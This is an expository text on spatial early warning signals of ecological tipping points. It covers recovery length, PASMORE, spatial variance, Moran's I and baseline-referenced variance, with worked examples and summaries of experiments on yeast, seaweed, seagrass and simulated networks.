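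The formula for a row shows that a fall in D can completely hide a slowdown in recovery. At Λ = 0.5 and D = 0.5, L is 0.57 patches. If Λ rises to 0.9 while D falls to 0.056, recovery takes more than six times as long, but L is still 0.57 and the density profile is no wider.

Habitat loss could produce this combination. Zelnik and colleagues simulated a network of 2,000 sites and removed some of the sites in two ways. Random removal left fewer links and longer routes between the remaining sites, which isolated them. Removal from the edges left a compact network in which disturbances mixed quickly. If a population loses habitat at random while its growth weakens, the two changes push L in opposite directions, and recovery length may give no warning.

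Measuring recovery time as well as L would show whether L rose because recovery slowed or because individuals moved farther. Since L² = κ/λ and the recovery time is 1/λ, dividing L² by the recovery time gives the diffusion coefficient κ. If L rises while κ stays constant, recovery has slowed. If κ rises in proportion to L², individuals are moving farther. However, someone must return to the site and follow a recovery, which loses much of the convenience of a snapshot. Van de Leemput and colleagues suggest combining the response in space with the response in time, which also separates the two explanations because the spread of a disturbance contains information about movement that the damaged spot alone does not.

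### A blurred boundary

Pollution, salt or shade usually fades gradually with distance from its source. Like a gradient in the soil, it shapes the density profile directly.

Suppose the stress fades with distance x from its source as e^(−x/w), where w is the distance over which it falls by 63 percent. When w differs from L, the settled shortfall is the sum of two parts, one fading over the distance L and the other over w. Far from the source, the part that fades over the longer distance dominates. If w is 3 patches, the tail of the profile fades over about 3 patches even as L rises from 0.57 to 1.53, so an observer measuring the tail would find the width of the stress and miss the slowdown.

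*A Generalized Spatial Measure for Resilience of Microbial Systems* (Renslow, Lindemann and Song, 2016) tested how much a gradual disturbance matters in a simulated microbial mat, a layered community of microbes. Light entered the mat from one side and the microbes moved away from it. When the light stopped, they moved back, and the faster species recovered its original density sooner. Half-point recovery length tracked recovery time correctly when there was a sharp edge between light and dark, but the correlation between the two measures was 0.0 when the light faded exponentially.

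Their replacement, which they named PASMORE (perturbation-adjusted spatial metric of resilience), weights each place by the strength of the disturbance there:

PASMORE = ∫ p(x)·f(x) dx

Here p is the strength of the disturbance at x, and f is whatever the observer measures, such as population density. The integral covers the region where the disturbance acts. In the simulated mat, the integral's correlation with recovery time was 1.0 for every shape of disturbance tested. Researchers rarely know the full shape of p, so Renslow and colleagues also approximated it with straight lines between a few measured points. The correlation was 0.96 with two points and 0.99 with three.

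In the mat, a high PASMORE value means slow recovery, because slow microbes are still in the light. In a row of yeast, a high value would instead mean a more robust population. For example, if three patches have stress weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, a robust row with densities of 20, 60 and 90 scores 72.5, and a weak one with densities of 5, 35 and 60 scores 37.5. PASMORE is also no longer a distance. Its value changes with the strength of the disturbance and with overall density, so two populations are comparable only if these match or the analyst corrects for them.

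The near-perfect correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the simulation made resilience depend on swimming speed and did not bring the population towards a tipping point. It shows that the half-point fails when the disturbance is gradual, and that weighting by the disturbance can correct this in one model. It did not test whether PASMORE gives early warning of a collapse, which Renslow and colleagues left for further work.

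### Tests on seaweed and seagrass

On rocky shores, the brown alga *Cystoseira amentacea* forms a dense canopy that shelters many other species. When the canopy deteriorates, low mats of algae called turfs can take over. Rindi (2016), in *Vectors of change leading to tipping points in marine benthic ecosystems*, used this change to test recovery length in the field. He compared how far turfs spread from degraded patches into healthier areas with different levels of canopy cover. The distance increased markedly as the canopy became sparser, as did other spatial warning signals.

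This was a harder test than the one on yeast, since waves, weather and differences between sites all add noise. Rindi also measured how far the turf advanced into the canopy it competes with, while the yeast experimenters measured how far the loss of the threatened population extended. The two distances should be related, because a canopy that recovers quickly will stop the turf sooner. But a sparse canopy also gives turf more light and space, so turf may spread farther even if the canopy's recovery has not slowed.

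*Spatial signatures of an approaching regime shift in Posidonia oceanica meadows* (Rindi, Mintrone and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment that tested the idea in seagrass. The researchers worked at the edge of areas where the seagrass had died and turf had colonised its old rhizomes (underground stems). They thinned the living canopy next to the edge by between 0 and 100 percent, then measured how far the turf advanced into it. Recovery length rose linearly with thinning. Spatial variance, the correlation between neighbouring points and the strength of large-scale patterns did not signal the degradation, while spatial skewness declined.

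The contrast is good evidence that an imposed boundary can reveal a change that natural fluctuations do not. An experiment in Rindi's thesis on biofilms, thin layers of microbes on shore rocks, found a similar contrast for recovery in time. As temperature increased, the biofilms took longer to recover from small disturbances, but the indirect warning signals did not reveal this change. The seaweed experiment is a partial exception because the indirect signals also worked there.

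The straight-line trend in the seagrass data is harder to reconcile with the theory of a fold. If movement stays constant, L should change little until the system is close to a tipping point, then rise steeply. However, the thinning scale need not be proportional to the distance from the fold, so a straight line does not rule out a fold. It also does not show where the tipping point lies. Rindi and colleagues showed that turf invades farther into a thinner meadow, which is useful to anyone managing the meadow. To attribute the trend to critical slowing down, an experimenter would also have to measure how quickly the thinned seagrass recovers and whether the turf itself spreads faster.

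## Spatial variance and spatial correlation

Measuring recovery length requires a bad patch next to healthier ones. Most landscapes have no such boundary, and an observer has only the densities of many patches, which chance has pushed up or down. Slow recovery should still raise the spatial variance and spatial correlation of those densities. Both effects follow from simple models, but movement between patches weakens the rise in variance, and ordinary weather can also raise correlation.

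### Two statistics from one snapshot

For N patches with densities x(1) to x(N) and mean x̄, the spatial variance is

V = Σ[x(i) − x̄]² / (N − 1)

Moran's I compares each patch's deviation from the mean with its neighbours' deviations:

I = (N/P) · Σ[x(i) − x̄]·[x(j) − x̄] / Σ[x(i) − x̄]²

The numerator sums over all P pairs of neighbours, and the denominator sums over all patches. The correlation is positive when neighbours tend to be on the same side of the mean, and negative when they tend to be on opposite sides.

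Six invented densities, placed in a row in two different orders, show how the two statistics differ.

| Densities along the row | Spatial variance | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 100, 100, 110, 110 | 80 | 0.6 |
| 90, 110, 100, 90, 110, 100 | 80 | −0.6 |

In the upper row, two of the five neighbouring pairs have deviations of the same sign, and the products of neighbouring deviations add up to 200. The squared deviations add up to 400, so I = (6/5)·(200/400) = 0.6. Rearranging the patches changes Moran's I but not the variance. If every deviation doubles, the variance quadruples and Moran's I stays the same.

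When patch values are arranged at random, Moran's I averages −1/(N − 1) for N patches, which is −0.2 for six patches and −0.11 for ten. The average is below zero because deviations from the mean must add up to zero, so the neighbour of a high patch is a little more likely to be low.

### The original arguments

Spatial variance is easier to justify than spatial correlation. Isolated patches under the same conditions are separate draws from one distribution, so their variance on a single day should average s²/(1 − Λ²), the same value that one patch shows over a long time. Spatial variance also seemed to work in models with movement. Dakos, van Nes and colleagues (2009), in *Spatial correlation as leading indicator of catastrophic shifts*, credit Guttal and Jayaprakash with showing that variance rises, and skewness peaks, before a lightly exploited resource tips into overexploitation. Kéfi,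 Guttal and colleagues (2014) explain the skewness in *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions*. A patch that chance has pushed towards the collapsed state takes longer to return than one pushed the other way, which stretches one side of the distribution.

Dakos and colleagues used two linked patches to argue for spatial correlation as a warning signal. Each patch recovers through its own growth, and exchange between the patches reduces the difference between them. Far from the tipping point, local growth dominates and the patches vary largely independently. Close to the tipping point, local recovery becomes very weak while exchange remains as strong as before, so the state of each patch depends mainly on its neighbour.

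For two identical patches with independent noise of equal strength, this gives a short formula. Let λ be the return rate and e the rate of exchange. The sum of the two deviations decays at the rate λ, and their difference decays at λ + 2e. The variance of each is inversely proportional to its decay rate, and from these two variances the correlation between the patches works out as

correlation = e/(λ + e)

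With e = 0.1 per day, the correlation is 0.13 when the return factor is 0.5 and 0.49 when it is 0.9, and the correlation approaches 1 at the tipping point. Without exchange, it is always zero.

This correlation describes how two patches vary together over many days, including days when both are high or both are low, but Moran's I subtracts the mean of a single snapshot. With only two patches, one lies as far above that mean as the other lies below it, so Moran's I is −1 however close the tipping point is. In a longer row, Moran's I can detect similarity between neighbours, but only similarity beyond what the whole row shares.

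Dakos and colleagues then simulated three ecosystems on a grid of 50 by 50 cells: a grazed resource, a lake receiving nutrients, and a shallow lake in which plants keep the water clear. They raised the stress in small steps, ran the model for 1,000 time steps at each level, and analysed the results only up to the first cell's collapse. Correlation between neighbouring cells tended to rise well before that collapse. In many of these simulations the cells also differed permanently, for example in growth rate, and exchange between cells reduced these differences as well as the random ones caused by noise. Two cells with different carrying capacities grew clearly more similar near the transition only if they were sufficiently connected and sufficiently different to begin with. The rising similarity could therefore come from the effect of exchange on either permanent or random differences, and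 the distinction between them is important.

### Why dispersal damps variance

The following calculation uses a row of ten patches to illustrate how movement affects the variance, and is not fitted to the yeast data. It assumes that random disturbances are independent and equally strong in all patches, that they occur after each day's dispersal and growth, and that cells that would leave the row stay in the end patch.

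Any set of deviations along such a row is a sum of ten wave-like patterns, numbered j = 0 to 9. Pattern 0 raises or lowers all patches by the same amount. Pattern 1 is high at one end and low at the other, and pattern 9 alternates from patch to patch. Each pattern fades independently of the others, with its own return factor:

Λ·(1 − D + D·cos(πj/10))

For pattern 0, the cosine is 1 and the return factor is Λ, because dispersal does not change a deviation that is the same everywhere. For the alternating pattern at D = 0.5, the return factor is only about 0.02 even when Λ is 0.9, because neighbours with opposite deviations cancel almost completely in one round of dispersal.

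A pattern with return factor F has variance s²/(1 − F²), where s² is the daily noise variance. The expected spatial variance is the average of these variances over patterns 1 to 9. Pattern 0 does not contribute because it shifts the mean along with the patches. The table gives variances as multiples of s². It also gives estimates of Moran's I, calculated from the expected values of its numerator and denominator.

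| | Variance, Λ = 0.5 | Variance, Λ = 0.9 | Moran's I, Λ = 0.5 | Moran's I, Λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated patches | 1.33 | 5.26 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| D = 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.81 | −0.05 | 0.23 |
| Complete daily mixing | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

In isolated patches the variance almost quadruples. At D = 0.5 it rises by about 60 percent, and under complete mixing it doesn't rise at all. The yeast results followed the same order. The population's recovery slows equally in all three cases, but under complete mixing the slowing appears only in the average density of the row, and a snapshot contains just one value of that average.

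Moran's I responds only at intermediate dispersal, because isolated patches don't influence each other and complete mixing leaves neighbours no more alike than distant patches. Even at D = 0.5, the rise of 0.28 is less than twice the random error for four rows of ten patches, which supports the yeast experimenters' explanation that they had too little data.

The damping also limits the spatial variance very close to the tipping point. As Λ approaches 1, the variance of isolated patches grows without limit, but at D = 0.5 the spatial variance of this row never exceeds about 4 times s², because only pattern 0 has a return factor that reaches 1, and pattern 0 does not contribute to the spatial variance. The limit is higher for a longer row, about 34 times s² for 100 patches, because its gentlest waves are nearly uniform over large stretches and fade almost as slowly as pattern 0.

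### Variance from fixed differences

Simulations by Fernández and Fort (2009), in *Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model*, show the same opposition between dispersal and variance, although the variance has a different source. They modelled a population on a square grid whose cells had random carrying capacities, and raised the harvest rate steadily from 1 to 3 over 1,000 steps. Most runs had no random daily disturbances, so the variance came from the fixed differences between cells. These differences mattered more as harvesting increased and parts of the grid fell to low density while others did not.

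They found these values at a harvest rate of about 2.08, where the variance peaked under weak diffusion. The last column is the covariance divided by the variance, which on a large grid is close to Moran's I.

| Diffusion strength | Spatial variance | Covariance of neighbours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.315 | 1.173 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.292 | 1.762 | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 1.626 | 1.458 | 0.90 |

Fernández and Fort concluded that variance is the better indicator when diffusion is weak, and that correlation may be more useful when diffusion is strong. In their results, the covariance between neighbours rises and then falls as diffusion increases, but the ratio of covariance to variance keeps rising. The covariance therefore falls mainly because the variance shrinks, rather than because neighbours become less alike. Comparing studies of "spatial correlation" requires checking whether each one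 calculated the covariance or the ratio.

The peak in variance was easy to detect, even in a sample of only nine points or when the harvest rate fluctuated randomly. But it came late. At a diffusion strength of 0.1, mean biomass had already fallen by almost half when the variance peaked. Freezing the harvest rate then saved part of the population under weak diffusion. At a strength of 0.5, the collapse continued unless the freeze came earlier, at a harvest rate of 1.9. That is close to the Maxwell point of the average cell, beyond which low-density areas can spread into healthy ones. Strong dispersal also weakened the variance signal.

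### Lasting differences and chance fluctuations

In any real landscape, some patches have better soil or more neighbours than others, and they would differ even on a day without random disturbance. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points on complex networks*, separates these lasting differences from chance fluctuations. He considers N units on a network, each with its own equilibrium and random deviations that average zero, and shows that

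expected spatial variance = S + Φ

S is the variance of the equilibrium values across units. Φ is the expected variance of the random deviations across units. The equation is exact at any distance from a tipping point, because the random deviations have zero mean and, on average, do not correlate with the equilibrium values.

Only Φ reflects slow recovery. If S stays at 100 while Φ triples from 10 to 30, the total rises from 110 to 130, an 18 percent increase that a survey could easily miss. If S instead falls from 100 to 70, the total drops from 110 to 100 even though recovery has slowed. S may well change, because the units' equilibria shift by different amounts as conditions worsen. Near a fold, S changes in proportion to the square root of the remaining distance but stays finite, and whether it rises or falls depends on the system, the network and the kind of stress.

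Φ can grow without bound. When a network nears a tipping point of this kind, one particular combination of deviations recovers more slowly than all others. Let v(i) be the relative amount by which unit i moves in that slow combination. Masuda finds that, close to the tipping point,

Φ ≈ σ²/(2λ) · (1 − ρ)/(N − 1)

where λ is the return rate of the slow combination, σ² is the strength with which noise excites it, and ρ measures how evenly the units take part:

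ρ = [Σv(i)]² / (N·Σv(i)²)

If four units move by equal amounts, ρ = 16/(4·4) = 1. If they move by 2, 1, 1 and 0, ρ = 16/(4·6) = 0.67. If two move up and two move down by the same amount, ρ = 0. As the system approaches a fold, λ falls as the square root of the distance to the fold. The spatial variance therefore grows as the inverse of that square root, provided that noise excites the slow combination and ρ is below 1.

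### Deviations that all units share

When ρ is exactly 1, the factor 1 − ρ is zero and the growing term vanishes. All units drift up and down together, so subtracting the mean removes the whole slow deviation. Masuda proves that this happens on a network where every unit has the same number of links, obeys the same rules, receives equally strong independent noise, and is pulled in the same direction as its neighbours. The spatial variance then approaches a finite value at the tipping point. The same cancellation produces the ceiling of 4 for the row of ten patches.

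If the units in a snapshot are identical, S is zero and all the variance comes from fluctuations. But if they are also evenly connected, their slow deviation is uniform and the snapshot cannot show it. Uneven units let the slow deviation show, but they also add lasting differences that may hide it. The variance of identical, connected units may still rise enough to be useful before it levels off, particularly in a large landscape. Isolated replicates avoid this trade-off because each has its own independent slow deviation.

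The shared origin of the fluctuations also limits how much a larger survey helps. With ten independent patches, the estimated variance has a random error of about 47 percent, and adding patches reduces that error. Near the tipping point of a connected network with ρ below 1, the fluctuations of all units come mainly from one random quantity, the current size of the slow deviation. The standard deviation of the spatial variance then approaches √2 times its mean, a random error of about 141 percent, whatever the number of units. A snapshot taken when the slow deviation is near zero will show little variance, even with thousands of patches.

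The yeast experimenters divided the standard deviation by the mean, which gives the spatial coefficient of variation. This ratio at first grows along with the standard deviation. According to Masuda, it usually levels off extremely close to the tipping point, because the slow deviation comes to dominate the mean as well and then cancels from the ratio. This limit may have little practical importance, because it requires fluctuations larger than the population's normal density, and a real population would have collapsed before reaching it. Masuda notes that his linear approximation may fail there for the same reason.

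### Why Moran's I and skewness have no fixed direction

Moran's I and skewness describe the shape of the deviations, not their size. As the slow combination comes to dominate, both therefore approach the values for its shape, which depends on the network.

As collapse approaches, Moran's I can rise in a row of patches but fall in a star. If the slow deviation in a row of ten patches is strongest at one end and declines evenly towards the other, Moran's I approaches 0.78, well above its neutral value of −0.11. In the star network from the later yeast experiment, if the nine side patches deviate equally and the centre deviates more, the centre lies on one side of the mean and all its neighbours lie on the other, so Moran's I approaches −1. An observer who expected a rise would mistake the star's approach to collapse for an improvement.

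Skewness in the star is no easier to interpret. If one patch differs from nine equal ones, skewness is 2.67 when that patch is higher and −2.67 when it is lower. When fluctuations are large, the slow deviation pushes the centre up about as often as down, so skewness would have opposite signs in successive surveys and average near zero.

Masuda simulated such reversals on five networks of 29 to 4,941 units, including a square grid, a network of jazz musicians linked by having played together, and the power grid of the western United States. Each unit had a high and a low stable state. He pushed the networks towards collapse by either weakening the links or changing an external stress, and computed five spatial indicators from single snapshots. The indicators disagreed, and the same indicator on the same network could reverse direction when the cause of the collapse changed. Subtracting each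 unit's earlier baseline can make variance a better signal, but Moran's I and skewness still have no fixed direction.

These results concern uneven networks. In a uniform row, Moran's I is expected to rise, as it does from −0.05 to 0.23 in the damping calculation. A forester surveying a fairly even plain can therefore reasonably look for rising correlation, but someone studying fishing grounds with a few well-connected hubs has to know the network before deciding which change to look for.

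Noise may also fail to excite the slow combination, or the observer may be measuring the wrong variable. In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) describe an extreme case in which a predator eats only adult prey. The predator collapses through a fold when its death rate reaches about 0.553. Near that point, the slow combination consists almost entirely of juvenile prey. When noise affected only the juveniles, their numbers fluctuated more and more strongly, but the numbers of adults and predators gave no warning. When noise affected only the adults, or all three groups identically, no group gave any warning. Boerlijst and colleagues computed each statistic from 50,000 time units, so a lack of data does not explain the missing warnings.

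They measured fluctuations over time in life stages rather than patches. They argue that the same reasoning applies to spatial correlation, because it also depends on the direction in which the system becomes unstable. In a survey of patches, the equivalent danger is a collapse that starts in a few places that chance disturbances rarely reach or that the survey leaves out.

### Noise that imitates a signal

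Weather, such as a dry week, usually affects neighbouring patches in much the same way and distant ones less so. In isolated patches that all recover at the same rate, the return factor cancels out, so the correlation between two patches' deviations equals the correlation between their random pushes. If storms become larger, neighbouring populations will therefore look increasingly alike, even with no migration and no loss of resilience.

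One of Yu and Liang's (2026) main objections to Moran's I, in *SpatioTemporal Causal Network Diagnostics for Geographic Tipping Point Early Warning*, is that it measures how alike places are without separating the influence of neighbours from that of shared weather. They propose looking for a group of places that fluctuate strongly, move together and have weak links to their surroundings. On a benchmark based on North Atlantic sea surface temperatures, their method scored 0.783 for separating warning periods from others, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Of the area that either the method or the benchmark identified as vulnerable, only 38 percent was identified by both. The Atlantic currents did not collapse during the period of observation, so these scores measure agreement with the benchmark's labels, not success in predicting a collapse.

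Noise that affects all patches identically adds nothing to the spatial variance. If half of the noise variance in a set of isolated patches comes from weather they all share, the spatial variance at Λ = 0.9 falls from 5.26 to 2.63 times the daily noise variance. A region where weather is becoming more uniform could therefore approach a tipping point with no rise in spatial variance. Weather shared by only a few neighbouring patches has a different effect, creating false correlation between them.

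Kéfi and colleagues list further causes of misleading trends, none of which requires a tipping point. Spatial correlation can rise because the environment has become patchier on a larger scale or individuals move more. Variance can change because random births and deaths matter more in a small population or the strength of the noise depends on density.

### What a shuffled map can test

Interpreting a value of Moran's I requires knowing what values chance alone would produce. Researchers usually check this with a null model, a set of artificial data that lacks the feature being tested. Kéfi and colleagues randomly shuffled the cells of a map 200 times, calculated the statistic for each shuffled map, and compared the real value with the range covering 95 percent of the shuffled values.

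The six densities from the start of this section can be arranged in 90 distinct orders. Six of these orders give a Moran's I of 0.6, the highest value any order gives, so a random arrangement would reach it about 7 percent of the time. No arrangement of these densities could therefore be significant at the customary 5 percent level in a test for positive correlation.

Shuffling can't test variance or skewness, because rearranging a map's values leaves both unchanged. Kéfi and colleagues describe a workaround called coarse-graining, which Eby, Guttal and others devised. The analyst divides both the real map and the shuffled maps into blocks, replaces each block by its average, and compares the variances of the averages. High and low values largely cancel within each block of a shuffled map, so its averages vary less than those of a map with real clusters.

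Averaging the six densities in pairs shows the effect. The clustered order becomes 90, 100, 110, with a variance of 100, while the alternating order becomes 100, 95, 105, with a variance of 25. The average variance across all random orders would be 40. Coarse-graining detects whether the variance lies in clusters, so it is closely related to a correlation test. It would miss a rise in variance among isolated patches, where slow recovery makes the deviations larger but leaves them randomly arranged.

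Kéfi and colleagues applied their methods to ten snapshots of simulated vegetation under progressively worse conditions. In a model that recorded biomass, variance and correlation rose towards the tipping point and skewness fell. In a model that recorded only whether each cell held plants, the results were similar except that variance fell just before the collapse. They attribute the difference to the type of data. In presence-absence data, the variance of a single cell is largest when plants cover half the ground and shrinks as cover approaches zero. A manager relying on this kind of map might therefore see the variance signal weaken as collapse approached.

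A shuffled map has no spatial structure, so almost any real landscape will differ significantly from it. A soil gradient or the effects of last month's storm will produce a significant result. Kéfi and colleagues call their null models rather simplistic for this reason. A significant result shows only that a spatial pattern exists. To connect the pattern with slow recovery, an observer also needs to see the statistic change along a gradient of stress, and to know that the soil, the weather and the movement of individuals did not change along the same gradient.

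### Evidence from lakes and coasts

That is hard to arrange in the field. In 2014, Kéfi and colleagues described empirical tests of spatial indicators as scarce. The field experiments on seaweed and seagrass gave different results. The indirect signals appeared in the seaweed, but variance and correlation failed to give warning in the seagrass.

In *Spatial early warning signals discerned from prey fish behavior*, Hodgson, Kitchell and colleagues looked for spatial warning signals in a whole ecosystem during an experimental regime shift. Based on theory, they looked for rising variance and correlation, a change in skewness, and a shift of the variation towards broad patterns. These signals are hard to test in fish because fish choose where to go. If prey fish crowd into safe places when danger increases, their distribution becomes more uneven and clustered within hours, whether or not the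 population has begun to recover more slowly.

Masuda's division of the variance may explain why the experiments on seaweed and seagrass are difficult to compare. Thinning a canopy brings it closer to collapse, but it also changes the lasting differences in cover between sampling points. A rise in variance may therefore come from the thinning itself, and variance may stay flat because these differences shrink while chance fluctuations grow. Repeated surveys of the same points could separate the two, because only the lasting differences reappear in every survey.

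## When spatial data give better warning than time series

A long record of one patch can reveal slow recovery, unless conditions change before the record is long enough. A survey of many patches can also reveal it, unless the patches are too few, too closely linked or too different from one another.

### Fast change and weak coupling

Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, varied the speed of change and the strength of coupling separately in a model with a fold. Each point in the model obeys

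dz/dt = (1/ε)·(z − z³/3 − μ) + noise

Here z is the state of the point and μ is the stress on it, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 per unit of time. The fold is at μ = 2/3, and the simulations stop at μ = 0.6, before the collapse. ε is the ratio of the system's response time to the time over which conditions change. If ε is small, the system stays close to its equilibrium as the equilibrium moves. Small deviations fade at the return rate (z² − 1)/ε, which falls from 2/ε at the start to zero at the fold.

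Ten of these points form a ring, and diffusion evens out the differences between neighbours. Clarke and colleagues described the coupling by ξ, the correlation length before the stress rises divided by the length of the ring. Their spatial signals were the variance across the ten points and the correlation between each point's deviation and its own deviation a moment later. They compared these with the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation of the ring's average in a sliding window. They scored each signal on how well it separated 5,000 runs with rising stress from runs with constant stress. A score of 0.5 again means guessing.

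Without coupling, the spatial signals scored higher than the time series at every speed. The time series had skill only when ε was below about 0.1, even with the best window length for each speed. With a poorly chosen window, the limit could fall below 0.01. The spatial signals kept some skill up to an ε of about 1, so they could give warning when conditions changed about ten times faster.

The following values, calculated from the model's equation for uncoupled points, show why.

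| ε | Recovery times in the whole run | Rise in variance by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84 | 3.0-fold |
| 0.1 | 9 | 2.0-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1-fold |

If the stress rose extremely slowly, the variance would rise 3.6-fold. At ε = 0.1 it still doubles, but the whole record spans only about nine recovery times. A single variance estimate from the whole record would have a random error of about 47 percent, and detecting a trend requires several estimates from shorter windows. A spatial snapshot doesn't need a time window, but at ε = 1 the fluctuations hardly have time to grow, which limits every method that relies on them. At the highest speeds, neither spatial nor time-series signals had any predictive skill.

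Coupling had the opposite effect. The spatial signals lost their skill when ξ reached about 1, because fluctuations were then similar all around the ring. The time series worked equally well at any coupling strength, because diffusion between points cancels out in the average.

The cause is the damping described in the previous section. As stress slowly rises, the variance of the ring's average rises 3.6-fold whatever the coupling. A snapshot shows only the differences between points, and the slowest of these to fade is a single wave spanning the ring. The variance of that wave rises 3.5-fold at ξ = 0.01, 2.1-fold at ξ = 0.1, and only 2 percent at ξ = 1. At ξ = 1, diffusion removes the wave about 40 times as fast as local recovery does, so weaker local recovery has almost no effect on the wave's variance.

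The yeast rows were far from this extreme. At a return factor of 0.5, a recovery length of 0.57 patches in a row of ten corresponds to a ξ of about 0.06. Coupling of that strength weakens the rise in spatial variance but does not eliminate it, which matches the experiment. Recovery length grows with coupling, so strong coupling prevents its use as a warning signal only when the region is too short to measure it.

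Clarke and colleagues also ran the model with falling stress, so any warning was a false alarm. The spatial signals gave fewer false alarms than the time series, especially when conditions changed quickly.

Assuming that conditions change over 50 years, they roughly estimated ε at 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest, 0.3 to 6 for the Atlantic overturning currents and 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet. They expect spatial signals to suit forests, where correlation lengths are fairly short. But their estimate for the Amazon is at or beyond the limit where spatial signals had any skill in the model, so spatial data may be better than a time series there and still not be good enough. Ocean currents respond slowly and vary together over long distances, so both kinds of data may fail.

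In the model, all points have the same equilibrium and are under the same stress. Clarke and colleagues conjecture that spatial signals can also work in more varied systems if the surveyed region is large compared with the correlation length and small compared with the distance over which the stress changes. A laboratory plate easily meets the second requirement, but a coastline with a pollution source at one end may not.

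### How many units a snapshot needs

A snapshot has to contain enough units for a change in variance to stand out from chance. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, use a standard result for n independent, normally distributed units with true variance σ². The variance of the variance estimate is 2σ⁴/(n − 1). Taking the square root and dividing by σ² gives

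relative random error = √(2/(n − 1))

The relative error of the estimated variance is 47 percent for 10 units, 32 percent for 20, 20 percent for 50 and 10 percent for 200. The relative error of the standard deviation is about half as large. MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025), in *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, recommend 50 or more samples for a reliable standard deviation, which corresponds to an error of about 10 percent.

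Suppose an observer surveys ten independent patches this year and another ten in five years. The variance among patches would have to more than triple for the rise to be significant at the 5 percent level. With 25 patches in each survey, it would only have to double.

Correlation between units reduces the useful number, because similar units partly repeat the same information. For normal data, the correlation between two squared deviations is the square of the correlation between the deviations themselves. The effective number of units is therefore roughly

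n / (1 + sum of a unit's squared correlations with all other units)

When estimating the variance, a long row of n patches whose correlation falls with distance d as e^(−d/L) is equivalent to n·tanh(1/L) independent patches. A row of 100 patches is therefore equivalent to 94 independent ones when L is 0.57 patches, 57 when L is 1.53, and 20 when L is 5. Over that range, the random error of the variance rises from about 15 to 32 percent. Since L grows as a tipping point nears, a survey of linked patches becomes less precise.

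Successive readings from a single patch are also correlated. With a return factor of Λ, n daily readings count as about n·(1 − Λ²)/(1 + Λ²) independent ones, so 200 readings at Λ = 0.9 count as only about 21. Matching the precision of one snapshot of 20 isolated patches takes about 33 days of readings from one patch at Λ = 0.5 and about 190 days at Λ = 0.9. The snapshot is equally precise at either value of Λ, so its advantage over the time series grows as recovery slows.

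The formula for the effective number of units does not apply when all units are equally correlated, because subtracting the mean removes the variation they share. According to Masuda's theory, adding units hardly reduces the random error when a network is uneven and close to a tipping point.

### Lasting differences between units

Even a large survey can be misleading if its units have always differed. MacLaren and colleagues tested six spatial signals in simulations on 35 networks, 30 of them from real data. They counted a signal as successful if it rose clearly faster near the tipping point than far from it, or if it first fell and then rose markedly near the tipping point.

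The coefficient of variation succeeded in 76.3 percent of cases, skewness in 69.4 percent, variance in 54.3 percent and Moran's I in 48.0 percent. Kurtosis, which measures how prominent extreme values are, succeeded in 42.3 percent. No signal was best in every scenario.

The cause of the collapse could reverse a signal, as in Masuda's simulations. MacLaren and colleagues, for example, simulated units with a high and a low stable state on a network of interacting medicines. When they strengthened the coupling until units jumped to the high state, the coefficient of variation rose steadily. When they weakened it until units fell to the low state, the coefficient of variation fell for most of the approach and rose only very near the end. Well-connected units in this model receive the most support from their neighbours, so they lose the most when coupling weakens, and the units become more alike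 as they approach collapse.

Most of the signals were noisier on a square grid of 100 units, all with the same number of links, than on the uneven networks. On the grid, the coefficient of variation succeeded in eight of ten scenarios, Moran's I in five and skewness in two. On an uneven network, the units closest to their own thresholds move away from the rest, which can produce a strong signal. This signal comes from changes in the lasting differences between units, not directly from slow recovery, so its direction depends on the network and on the cause of the collapse.

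Bandara and colleagues propose subtracting each unit's own baseline before calculating the variance:

V(Δ) = variance across units of [x(i) − b(i)]

Here x(i) is the current state of unit i, and b(i) is that unit's average state over five early readings, taken far from the tipping point. An invented example with three units shows the effect.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
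| Baseline | 50 | 100 | 150 | 2,500 |
| Later density | 45 | 85 | 120 | 1,408 |
| Change from baseline | −5 | −15 | −30 | 158 |

The ordinary variance falls by almost half, which an observer could mistake for an improvement. V(Δ) rises from 0 to 158 because the units have declined by different amounts.

Bandara and colleagues tested the method in four models: units with a high and a low state, species that benefit one another, a spreading epidemic, and genes that regulate one another. In separate runs of each model, they changed the coupling, the stress or both. Some runs started in the low state and others in the high one, which made ten scenarios. They simulated each scenario on 40 networks of 29 to 6,927 units, including food webs, a group of dolphins and the London Underground.

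The average V(Δ) across the networks rose as the tipping point approached in all ten scenarios. Bandara and colleagues also tested whether the rise steepened, since a steady rise does not show that a tipping point is close. In eight scenarios, the rise steepened significantly in at least 85 percent of the networks, and the lowest share in any scenario was 60 percent. When coupling weakened, the rise in ordinary variance steepened significantly in at most 20 percent of the networks in each of the four models.

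Dividing by the baseline worked almost as well as subtracting it. Division suits units measured on different scales but becomes unstable when a baseline is near zero. Neither method made skewness, kurtosis or Moran's I reliable.

They then compared one snapshot with time series from ten randomly chosen units per network, recording up to 200 nearly independent readings from each unit at every level of stress or coupling. In all ten scenarios, these single-unit records performed worse on average than V(Δ). Observing about 20 percent of the units worked nearly as well as observing all of them, and choosing units at random worked about as well as the other selection rules. Random error is about 2.2 times as large with a fifth of the units, so observing only a fifth is safer in a network of thousands than in one of 29.

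All of this evidence comes from simulations of simplified models, and Bandara and colleagues leave tests on real systems to later work. Each time series used for comparison recorded only one unit, and a record of all the units over time would have contained far more information. In 15 of the 40 networks, the full snapshot contained more than 200 measurements.

The baseline for V(Δ) also requires data on the same units from when the system was still safe, so a single snapshot is not enough. An observer who starts measuring late would treat an endangered state as normal and miss the changes that had already happened.

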